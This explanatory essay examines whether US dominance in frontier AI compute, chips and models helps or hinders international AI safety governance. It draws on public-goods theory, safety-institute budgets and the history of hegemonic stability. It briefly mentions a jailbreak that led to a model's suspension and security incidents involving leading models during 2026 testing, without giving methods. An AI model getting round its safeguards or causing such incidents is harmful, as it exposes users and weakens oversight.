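# Does a single dominant AI power make global safety governance easier or harder?

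## What dominance and safety governance mean, and how concentrated frontier AI is

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether states cooperate better when one of them is much stronger than the rest. Some think a single strong state can write the rules, fund the institutions behind them and pressure states that break them. The best-known version of this view is hegemonic stability theory, the claim that open and orderly international systems need one dominant state to create and maintain them. Others think such a state frightens its neighbours into resisting it, ends up paying other states' share of the costs, and exempts itself from inconvenient rules.

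The dispute now applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American companies build the best models and own most of the computers that run them. Those models can cause harm across borders, for example through cyberattacks, so one country's rules only partly protect it. Whether American dominance makes shared rules easier or harder to establish is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind and degree of dominance.

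### The basic terms

A *dominant power*, or *hegemon*, is a state with far more of the relevant resources than any other, whether or not the others consent to its position. It resembles a household on a private road that is far richer than the other eleven. A *regime* is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states follow in one area, such as trade or nuclear materials. The road's equivalent is the residents' understandings about parking and snow-clearing. A street lamp on the road is a *public good*, because it lights the way for people who never paid for it, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for the next. A household that enjoys the lamp but never helps pay for it is *free riding*.

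States are *balancing* when they build up their own strength, or ally with others, to check a stronger state. In frontier AI, *safety governance* means the rules and institutions whose purpose is to prevent severe harm: testing, audits, incident reporting, security requirements and limits on the speed of development.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Shares of chips and money measure only resources, and the actor with the most resources may still not get its way. Scholars dispute how far resources turn into outcomes.

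### Companies, the government and other states

People who talk about American dominance in AI often conflate the position of American companies, the US government's control over those companies, and American influence abroad.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. (Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.) The funding is overwhelmingly private. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Unlike nuclear physics and the internet, frontier AI mostly did not grow out of public funding, and the US government does not own the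 technology that makes the US strong in AI.

It is less clear how far the American government controls the country's frontier AI. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the same time, so the government could punish the company but still needed it. Export law seems to give the government more control. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic suspended its public model, Fable 5, days after launch, when the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, led to an export-control shutdown that affected every user. The relationship between firms and the state is more settled in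 China. Their interests do not always coincide there either, but Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command.

A government that fully controlled its AI companies might still fail to sway France or India. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, describe the leverage it would have. States that cannot build frontier models can adopt American or Chinese ones and become dependent, risking data theft, restricted service and worse terms of trade, or they can limit adoption and fall behind economically and militarily. This puts real pressure on those states, but the paper urges them to escape it by pooling their resources, and Goujon and colleagues consider it hubris for Washington to assume that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access. Companies also hold some of the leverage themselves, and Segal points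 out that they could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

A US safety rule can bind a developer in another country only if American companies hold something the developer needs, the US government can direct those companies, and the developer's government would rather comply than go without it. Large American market shares establish only the first of these conditions.

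### Who has the compute

The most widely circulated figures, from Abecassis and colleagues, are about 75% of global AI compute capacity for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The American and Chinese figures are based on a count by Epoch AI, which added up the performance of known AI chip clusters in each country as of May 2025.

This count has three limitations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the data, warns that a cluster's location does not settle who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The count is also a fairly small sample. Abecassis and colleagues chart 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000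 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. These add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The two dates may differ by some months, but the well-known 75% still rests on roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute.

It still holds up surprisingly well. In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates from quite different data, customs records combined with figures for domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, using Epoch's data on who owns chips, measured in gigawatts of power. Measuring in power probably overstates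 China's share of computing, because Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for a given amount of computing.

Smuggling is the largest known source of error in estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That median implies a Chinese total near 2 million, about 12% of Stanford's world figure. The smuggling estimate leaves out computing that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed in spring 2026. China therefore probably has between 10% and 15% of the world's AI compute, and access to a somewhat larger share when rented computing is included. The United States has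 between five and seven times as much compute as China on any of these counts.

### Chips and money

Chip design is even more concentrated. Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by sales value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Stanford HAI attributes a little over 60% of the world's compute to the company. The two figures are compatible because the first measures sales in a single quarter, while the second measures the computing power of all installed chips, including those that Google and Amazon supply.

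Nvidia does not manufacture its chips, however. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on equipment and materials from single suppliers across Asia and Europe. These are chokepoints, supplies that many need and few control, so suppliers can attach conditions to access. They explain much of China's difficulty. Goujon and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips (finer than the 7-nanometre process) is more than eleven times what Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce at 7 nanometres. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also finds that even if Huawei obtained smuggled memory chips equal to ten times its domestic supply, its 2028 output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

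So the United States has a strong hold on China, but it shares that hold with Taiwan and several other governments, which could in principle refuse to cooperate. China also has chokepoints of its own. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical minerals, and Goujon and colleagues describe how it responded to American chip restrictions in 2023 by targeting gallium and germanium. Germanium is used in fibre-optic cable, and data centres need large amounts of that cable.

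Spending is less lopsided than compute. Abecassis and colleagues cite expected 2025 spending on AI infrastructure of over $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion by China, a ratio of about three to one. The gap in compute is wider partly because compute is a stock built up over several years while spending is a yearly flow, and presumably also because export controls keep Chinese buyers from getting the best chips, so their money buys less compute. Revenue may be a better guide to who can sustain this spending. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

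### How many months ahead the best American models are

A lead is the time a trailing developer or country needs to match what the leader can do now. Nobody can observe this in advance, so researchers measure past gaps instead. They take a Chinese model, find the American model that first reached the same level, and count the months between the two releases.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does this by running both countries' models through the same benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It combines the scores using item response theory, a technique from exam marking that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.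 In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Other measures make the gap look very small. According to Business Today (2026), the Stanford report called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures come from different measures, so the difference between 2.7% in March and 9% in May does not mean the gap tripled in two months.

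Percentages depend heavily on which tests go into the average. In CAISI's own results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems that were too easy for both models to show much difference between them. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the same two models scored 41.7% and 80.1%. An average over many easy tests will show near-parity between models that are far apart on hard ones. The hard tests deserve more weight for questions about dangerous capabilities.

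A lag measured in months can also understate a gap in capability. GLM-5.2 matched the cyberattack skill of an American model only four months older, a shorter lag than its overall one. Yet it scored 21.4% on a software exploitation benchmark where Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, because American models had improved very fast in those four months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of the next strong Chinese model, found a similar gap. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. It did complete the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which matters because its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it.

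The measured gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier one. An analyst can match it to the next model up, match it to the next one down, or fit trend lines through both countries' results. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching overstates or understates the gap depending on the direction, and prefers trend lines. The research programme SPAR found in March 2026 that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. All these comparisons leave out anything laboratories have built but not released.

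The best estimate is that Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones in the first half of 2026, but how the gap will change is uncertain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may slip up to nine months behind under new American restrictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Both are forecasts, and earlier forecasts have been wrong. RAND predicted in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would likely match American models that year, but it did not do so on Epoch's index.

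### Why so much compute gives so short a lead

The United States has seven times China's compute but a lead of only seven months, partly because national totals include a lot of computing unrelated to building the best model. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. A Chinese developer has to match the compute of one laboratory, which is much less than the American total.

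It also takes less computation to follow than to lead. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch's index. Four months later Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1, within the margin of error, and Epoch's estimates imply that its training took roughly a hundredth of the computation. (Epoch marks the Grok estimate as speculative, but the gap would still be large if the estimate were wrong several times over.) Followers owe part of this saving to the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. If the analysis is right, the measured lag depends partly on how well American companies guard their models.

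The strongest Chinese models are also mostly open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's index. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and its users can remove its safeguards. Any control that comes from owning the best model therefore lasts only months for a given level of capability.

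Compute is still important. RAND argued in 2025 that total compute matters most for *using* AI across an economy, since every running copy of a model needs chips. A country whose best model is half a year behind can be much further behind in how many copies it can run.

### In which layers the United States is dominant

Goujon and colleagues score eight layers of the AI industry from 0 to 4, mainly on market share. Their "G7+" consists of the G7 countries, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

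| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Two of the rows are easy to misread. The semiconductor score averages equipment, materials and fabrication but omits chip design, where Nvidia's position would raise the American score considerably. The AI model score combines capability with adoption, so China's cheap and popular open models put it slightly ahead even though its best model is weaker.

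The United States is clearly dominant in AI compute, but in chips it is dominant only together with its allies. It also leads in models, though it is hard to call that lead dominance when China will have equivalent models in half a year. Segal calls the AI world bipolar because the United States and China are both well ahead of everyone else. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, and the same two countries rank first and second in computing clusters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, where holding back any one developer achieves little. China is dominant in raw materials and devices. Which of these layers matters depends on the rule. A limit on very large training runs works through chips and data centres, where the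 American position is strongest, while a rule about who may use a dangerous capability has to work despite models that anyone can download.

Dominance could affect safety governance by several routes, and more than one can operate at the same time:

- The strongest state may gain so much from safety research, testing and monitoring that it pays for them alone, while others free-ride.
- It may make access to its market, its chips or its models conditional on others meeting its standards.
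- It may use its lead to slow down and take precautions without losing first place.
- Its strength may provoke others to balance, by building their own chips and models or by staying out of any regime it runs.
- It may refuse rules that bind itself, since no other state can easily compel it, and leave the rest to write rules that do not cover the most capable systems.

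## When one state pays for a common good and others free-ride

A state that gains enough from AI safety work may pay for it without waiting for others. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic version of this argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep partly because no country was both able and willing to keep its markets open and lend to others in a crisis. Economic stability benefits even countries that do nothing to produce it, so small and medium-sized countries have a reason to leave the work to someone else. *Hegemonic stability theory*, a later assessment of the evidence, quotes his conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". In a 1981 article, Kindleberger argued that the world economy had more to fear from too little power than from too much, because there were many would-be free riders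 and few leaders.

### When a state will pay alone

Suppose a safety institute costs 30 and brings the world benefits worth 100. A state will pay for it alone if its own share of the benefits is worth more than the cost. A state that receives half the benefits gains 50, pays 30 and is 20 better off. The other states get the remaining 50 without paying.

With four equal states, each gains only 25, which is less than the cost. None of them pays, so no one provides the good, even though it is worth more than three times its cost. In this example, a state needs more than 30% of the benefit before it will act alone. Mancur Olson, the economist whose work Kindleberger drew on, called a group "privileged" if it has at least one member with enough to gain to act alone.

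Duncan Snidal replied in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can provide the common good that the single state did. Any two of the four equal states gain 50 between them. If they split the cost, each pays 15 and comes out 10 ahead. Snidal concluded that the decline of a dominant state could even leave everyone better off and divide the costs and benefits more fairly.

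It is hard to settle which two states pay. A state outside the pair gains 25 without paying, while each member gains only 10 after costs, so all four would rather be outside. Once a pair exists, it is fairly stable, because either member would lose the good by leaving. A group of three is less stable. Each member gains 15 after costs, but any one of them could leave and gain 25 if the other two kept paying. Groups therefore tend to shrink towards the smallest number that can cover the cost. With twenty equal states, each gaining 5, that number is seven, and seven governments will find it much harder to agree than two.

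Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but thought his defence of it was ill-founded, so they built a different model to support it. Critics also doubted that the theory's main example, open trade, was a public good, because a country can shut others out of its market and so can ask for something in return for letting them in. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists the public-good assumption among three that critics had challenged, along with the premises of free trade and of a privileged group.

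Similarly, others can free-ride on some AI safety work but not all of it. Nobody can charge for a testing method after publishing it, but a government can keep test results confidential, and a company can decide who sees a model before release.

Snidal also distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the dominant state pays for the good, from a coercive version, in which it makes other states contribute and so needs leverage as well as money.

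### Why the largest state pays more than its share

Most public goods can be supplied in larger or smaller amounts. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allies called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that alone, Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy four. As allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys. If both kept buying the same amounts, they would have fourteen units, more than either thinks is worth the price. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total is ten. Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any when ten units are already available, so Big Atlantis ends up paying for all of them.

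This extreme result doesn't account for the extra money that free defence leaves Little Atlantis, some of which it may spend on defence. With that included, Little Atlantis usually pays something, but still less than its proportional share.

The total is also too small. Suppose an eleventh unit costs 10 and is worth 8 to Big Atlantis and 5 to Little Atlantis. Together they would gain from buying it, but neither will buy it alone.

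The larger ally gains little from making threats. It values the alliance more, so it would lose more by withdrawing, and it has less to gain from bargaining hard because the small ally's contribution would be small anyway. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore thought American appeals to fairness were likely to cause resentment without raising much money.

They tested the model on the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. If it was right, countries with larger economies should have spent a larger percentage of their income on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and its defence percentage was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. In 1960 it was 0.635. Both results were statistically significant at the 5% level.

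The 1964 result is sensitive to individual countries. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence percentage, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. The correlation rises to about 0.73 if Portugal is left out, but falls to about 0.36 if the United States is left out instead, which is too low to be significant with thirteen countries. The test is therefore better evidence about one very large ally than about a general effect of size.

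Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern at the United Nations. Across 97 members, larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions (a correlation of 0.404). The pattern reversed for NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, where smaller economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their national income (a correlation of −0.538). Each member had agreed to pay a fixed percentage of any addition, and many of the smaller members kept the facilities built on their territory. A large state does not have to overpay if members share the cost of each addition.

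Later tests of NATO gave mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between size and effort had weakened since the late 1960s, as NATO came to rely more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country that has them. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found in 2014 that the link had returned after 2004. In *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities* (1990), Hildebrandt questioned the usual measure of effort. He proposed counting only the part of a country's spending that benefits its allies, and dividing it by national income plus the benefit the country receives from allied spending.

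Exposure to danger also affects how much a state contributes. NATO estimated that in 2024 Poland spent about 4.1% of its national income on defence and the United States about 3.4%. Olson and Zeckhauser's model allows for this because a state's contribution depends on how much it values the good, which doesn't always match the size of its economy.

### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

In all these examples, one state's money can replace another's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods work differently. The level of a *best-shot good* depends on the single largest contribution. Scott Barrett's example in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is an asteroid heading for Earth. If one country deflects it, every country is safe, and a second, weaker attempt adds nothing.

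The level of a *weakest-link good* depends on the participant who does the least. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each owner builds a dyke along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so a rich owner gains nothing by raising a dyke that is already higher than the neighbours'. Sandler added intermediate cases, in which the weakest effort matters most but the others also matter.

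AI safety includes goods of both kinds:

| Task | What the result depends on | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research or testing methods | The best work that anyone publishes | Best-shot |
| Testing a particular model | The best test by anyone with access to it | Best-shot, among those with access |
| Reporting incidents | The total that all developers disclose | Neither: contributions add up |
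| Keeping a dangerous model's parameters secret | The least secure holder of a copy | Weakest-link |
| Preventing a catastrophe that any developer could cause | Mostly the riskiest developers | Near weakest-link |

A dominant state is well placed to supply best-shot goods, because it has the resources to make the best attempt and other states lose little by not trying. It can do much less to supply weakest-link goods unless it can change what other states and their developers do.

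A small calculation shows how much less. Suppose each developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe over a given period, and that these chances are independent. The total risk is then 1 minus the probability that every developer avoids one:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first developer's risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. If a careful leader has a 1% risk and five followers have a 2% risk each, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁵, or about 10.5%. Making the leader perfectly safe would lower the total only to about 9.6%, while making one follower perfectly safe would lower it to about 8.7%. If one follower were instead reckless, with a 20% risk, the total would rise to about 27%. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real risks.

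The leader can reduce total risk more by helping the followers than by perfecting its own systems. If it published a technique that halved each follower's risk, and the followers used it, the total would fall to about 5.9%, even though the leader's own risk stayed at 1%. The production of safety research is a best-shot good, but how much the research reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how widely developers adopt it.

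A dominant state is also in a better position than a dominant company, because several of the strongest developers are American and one government could in principle bind them all. If the leader and three of the five followers were American, and regulation cut the risk from each of those four to 0.5%, total risk would again be about 5.9%, most of it from the two foreign developers.

The result reverses if the leader's systems carry most of the risk. If the leader's risk is 10% and each of five followers' is 0.5%, the total is about 12.2%, and making the leader perfectly safe lowers it to about 2.5%. This could well be the real situation, because the most capable systems can do the most damage and raise new problems. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American leaders, were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard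 against AI risks* links the growing pressure on governments to regulate AI to those incidents. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so followers soon have systems about as capable as the ones that caused concern. If they then take fewer precautions, the weakest-link picture applies again.

### Who pays for testing and research

The US government is not the main funder of public AI safety testing, at least judging by the government bodies set up for that purpose. We would expect it to be if dominance led a state to pay for best-shot goods.

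In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and it gives away much of its testing software, including the widely used tool Inspect. It has also committed more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as a total rather than a yearly amount (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

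Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American equivalent, CAISI, in fiscal 2026. Britain's £66 million was worth nearly nine times as much at that October's exchange rate. Because the American economy is seven or eight times the size of Britain's, Britain spends roughly sixty times more relative to national income. This is the opposite of the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO. Even the $55 million Congress gave CAISI's parent agency for all AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million, is well below the British figure.

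The American budget may grow. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved unanimously in committee in June, that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The increase would have made the two countries' budgets roughly equal.

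CAISI produced useful public work in 2026, including comparisons of Chinese and American models. But by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people thought closer ties might bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. American security agencies may do further testing in secret, but other countries can make little use of secret results.

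The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is mainly a regulator and most of its staff do not do research. The European Commission has bought some of the testing expertise it needs from outside contractors. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million, close to CAISI's annual budget, for technical help assessing severe risks from AI models.

Companies probably spend more on safety research than all of these bodies together, but their safety budgets are hard to measure because much of what a developer calls safety work also makes its product more reliable. Developers also keep some of the results private. If just a thousandth of the $109 billion or more that private investors put into American AI in 2024 had gone into safety research that the companies then published, that spending would have exceeded the British institute's annual budget. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind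 all publish such research regularly, so the dominant country may well be the largest supplier of published safety research even though its government is not.

Companies are unreliable funders of public goods because they can withdraw their support when their priorities change. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount.

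British testing also depends on American companies. Britain pays for many of the testers, but American companies supply most of the models they test, and the institute needs the companies' agreement to examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI against biological threats.

### Why Britain pays for so much of the testing

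The simplest explanation is that testing is cheap. If the institute in the earlier example, with benefits of 100, cost 1 instead of 30, any state that received more than 1% of the benefit would pay for it alone. Britain produces around 3% of the world's output, and £66 million is a small sum for a government that size. Several middle-sized states could each afford a good this cheap, so a dominant state is unnecessary.

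Britain also gets something for itself. Ministers presented the October package as a way to lead the world in AI safety and security, and the institute's expertise gives Britain a say in technical discussions that its AI industry alone would not. Olson and Zeckhauser saw something similar in NATO, where a small country could buy prestige cheaply by paying a larger share of the infrastructure bill.

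A defender of the public-goods theory could reply that Britain values safety testing more than the United States does. That would fit Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which the state that values a good most pays most for it. But it would weaken Kindleberger's conclusion, because the state that pays would no longer have to be the dominant one. The reply also risks being circular if the only evidence that Britain values testing more is that it spends more.

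The better defence is that testing existing models costs relatively little, but developing reliable ways to control much more capable systems could require very large amounts of compute, and Britain has far less of it than the United States. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the institute warned the prime minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. Nobody has a good estimate of what a solution would cost, but if it costs billions, perhaps only the United States, China or a group of other states could pay for it.

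### Which free riding does harm

Inspect is a public good, so a government that uses it without having paid does no harm, and may do some good because more developers get better tests. The United States is partly free-riding on Britain here, and if British tests are good enough, an identical American set would add little.

When every state waits for another to pay, the field gets too little research. The shortage is hard to spot because slow progress might equally mean that the problem is difficult.

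Unlike any other government, the US government could pass a law requiring American developers to let it examine their unreleased models, while Britain can examine them only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 President Trump instead asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. If Washington leaves the examination of these models to others, a better-funded British institute cannot fully replace it.

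The most harmful free rider is the developer that skips precautions while others take them. It saves time and money, but everyone shares the added risk. More research funding from the dominant state will not stop this unless it makes precautions cheaper or easier for that developer to adopt.

Helping the weakest link sometimes works. Smallpox eradication required every country to stop transmission, and some could not afford to do so alone. According to Barrett, international donors paid about a third of the roughly $300 million cost, a bargain for rich countries, which could then stop vaccinating their own populations. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) contains a British offer that follows the same logic. Britain would share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards for the G20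 to discuss. This should help governments and developers that want to test models properly but do not know how, though it does much less about a developer that has the knowledge and would rather release its models sooner.

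## Whether dominant states produced stable trade and monetary systems

Kindleberger based his claim that the world economy needs one stabiliser mostly on the slump of the 1930s. Other scholars tested it on the rest of the last two centuries, concentrating on two dominant states, nineteenth-century Britain and the United States after 1945. They asked whether trade was more open and currencies steadier when those states were strongest.

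### What a leader should have done in the 1930s

Kindleberger argued that in a crisis, a leading country should keep its market open to goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad when private investors stop, and make emergency loans to countries facing a financial panic. These loans make it an international *lender of last resort*, much like a central bank that lends to a commercial bank during a run. Currency panics spread much as bank runs do. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their money for gold at a fixed price. When one government broke that promise, people holding other currencies hurried to exchange theirs for gold.

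Kindleberger argued that the world economy had no lender of last resort between the wars, according to Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (1996). Britain had become too weak for the role, and the United States had the resources but used few of them. Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) describes how the United States raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, when the Smoot-Hawley Tariff set off widespread protectionism in other countries. American lending abroad also shrank in the late 1920s. Germany had relied on those loans to pay reparations to Britain and France, which owed war debts to the United States. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold shortly before a conference meant to repair the monetary system.

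It is less certain that a willing leader could have stopped the panic. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, points out that Britain quickly borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris in 1931. Short-term lending to all the countries under pressure came to about $1 billion, or 5% of world imports, a larger share than the International Monetary Fund had available in the mid-1970s. Britain still had to leave the gold standard that September. A much larger loan might have saved the pound if investors had simply panicked, but it would only have delayed the collapse if the British economy could not support the exchange rate. Historians disagree about which was the case. The argument is stronger for the leader's other two jobs, keeping markets open and maintaining lending, because Eichengreen agrees that closed markets and the fall in lending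 made the crisis worse, especially outside Europe.

### Krasner's six periods

Krasner turned the idea into a theory about trade. A large, advanced economy earns more under open trade. It also gains political power, because it can threaten to close its borders, which would hurt its partners more than itself. Small states want open trade because they depend on it. Medium-sized states might support or oppose it, and the dominant state can persuade them by offering access to its market, or pressure them by withholding aid or competing with their exports.

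Stephen Krasner's "State Power and the Structure of International Trade" (1976) measures openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. It measures power by income per person, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment. The theory it tests predicts that trade opens while a dominant state is rising and closes when that state declines.

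| Period | What happened to trade | Leading economic power | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opened | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closed modestly | Britain, starting to decline | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opened | Britain, declining further | No |
| 1919–1939 | Closed | United States, rising | No |
| 1945–1960 | Opened | United States, far ahead | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | Opened further | United States, declining | No |

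Britain began cutting tariffs in the 1820s and in 1846 repealed the Corn Laws, which protected its grain farmers. Its 1860 treaty with France led to similar agreements across Europe. The United States stayed out and kept its tariffs high. The American economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, so British dominance was always limited to part of the world.

Between 1880 and 1900, cheap American grain led Germany, France, Italy and Russia to raise tariffs. Krasner links this to Britain's relative decline, but his own figures only weakly support the link. Britain's share of world trade was 2.22 times its nearest rival's in 1880 and still 2.17 times in 1890, while its lead in foreign investment grew slightly. Krasner's explanation works only if a small decline in Britain's position mattered more than its still very large lead.

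Trade grew again before the First World War, helped by a burst of European lending that financed exports, even though Britain's lead had shrunk further. The period between the wars fits the theory least well, because the United States had become the strongest economy yet led the way in closing trade. Krasner did not settle whether it was strong enough to keep trade open, since its share of world trade was only 26% above that of any other state, but it made little effort to do so. After 1945 the United States did what the theory predicts, cutting tariffs and using its economic leverage to make Britain end preferential trade within the empire. Openness continued to increase after 1960, as West Germany caught up.

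Krasner attributed the cases that did not fit his theory to delays in changing policy. Policies strengthen the groups that benefit from them, and those groups defend the policies even after the national interest has changed. British free trade enriched the bankers of the City of London, who resisted closing the economy long after Britain had lost its lead. In the United States, the delay kept the economy closed. Congressional committees set tariffs in the 1920s, so almost any industry could obtain protection, and it took the Depression for Congress to give the president more control. Krasner argued that states usually change policy only in response to a disaster.

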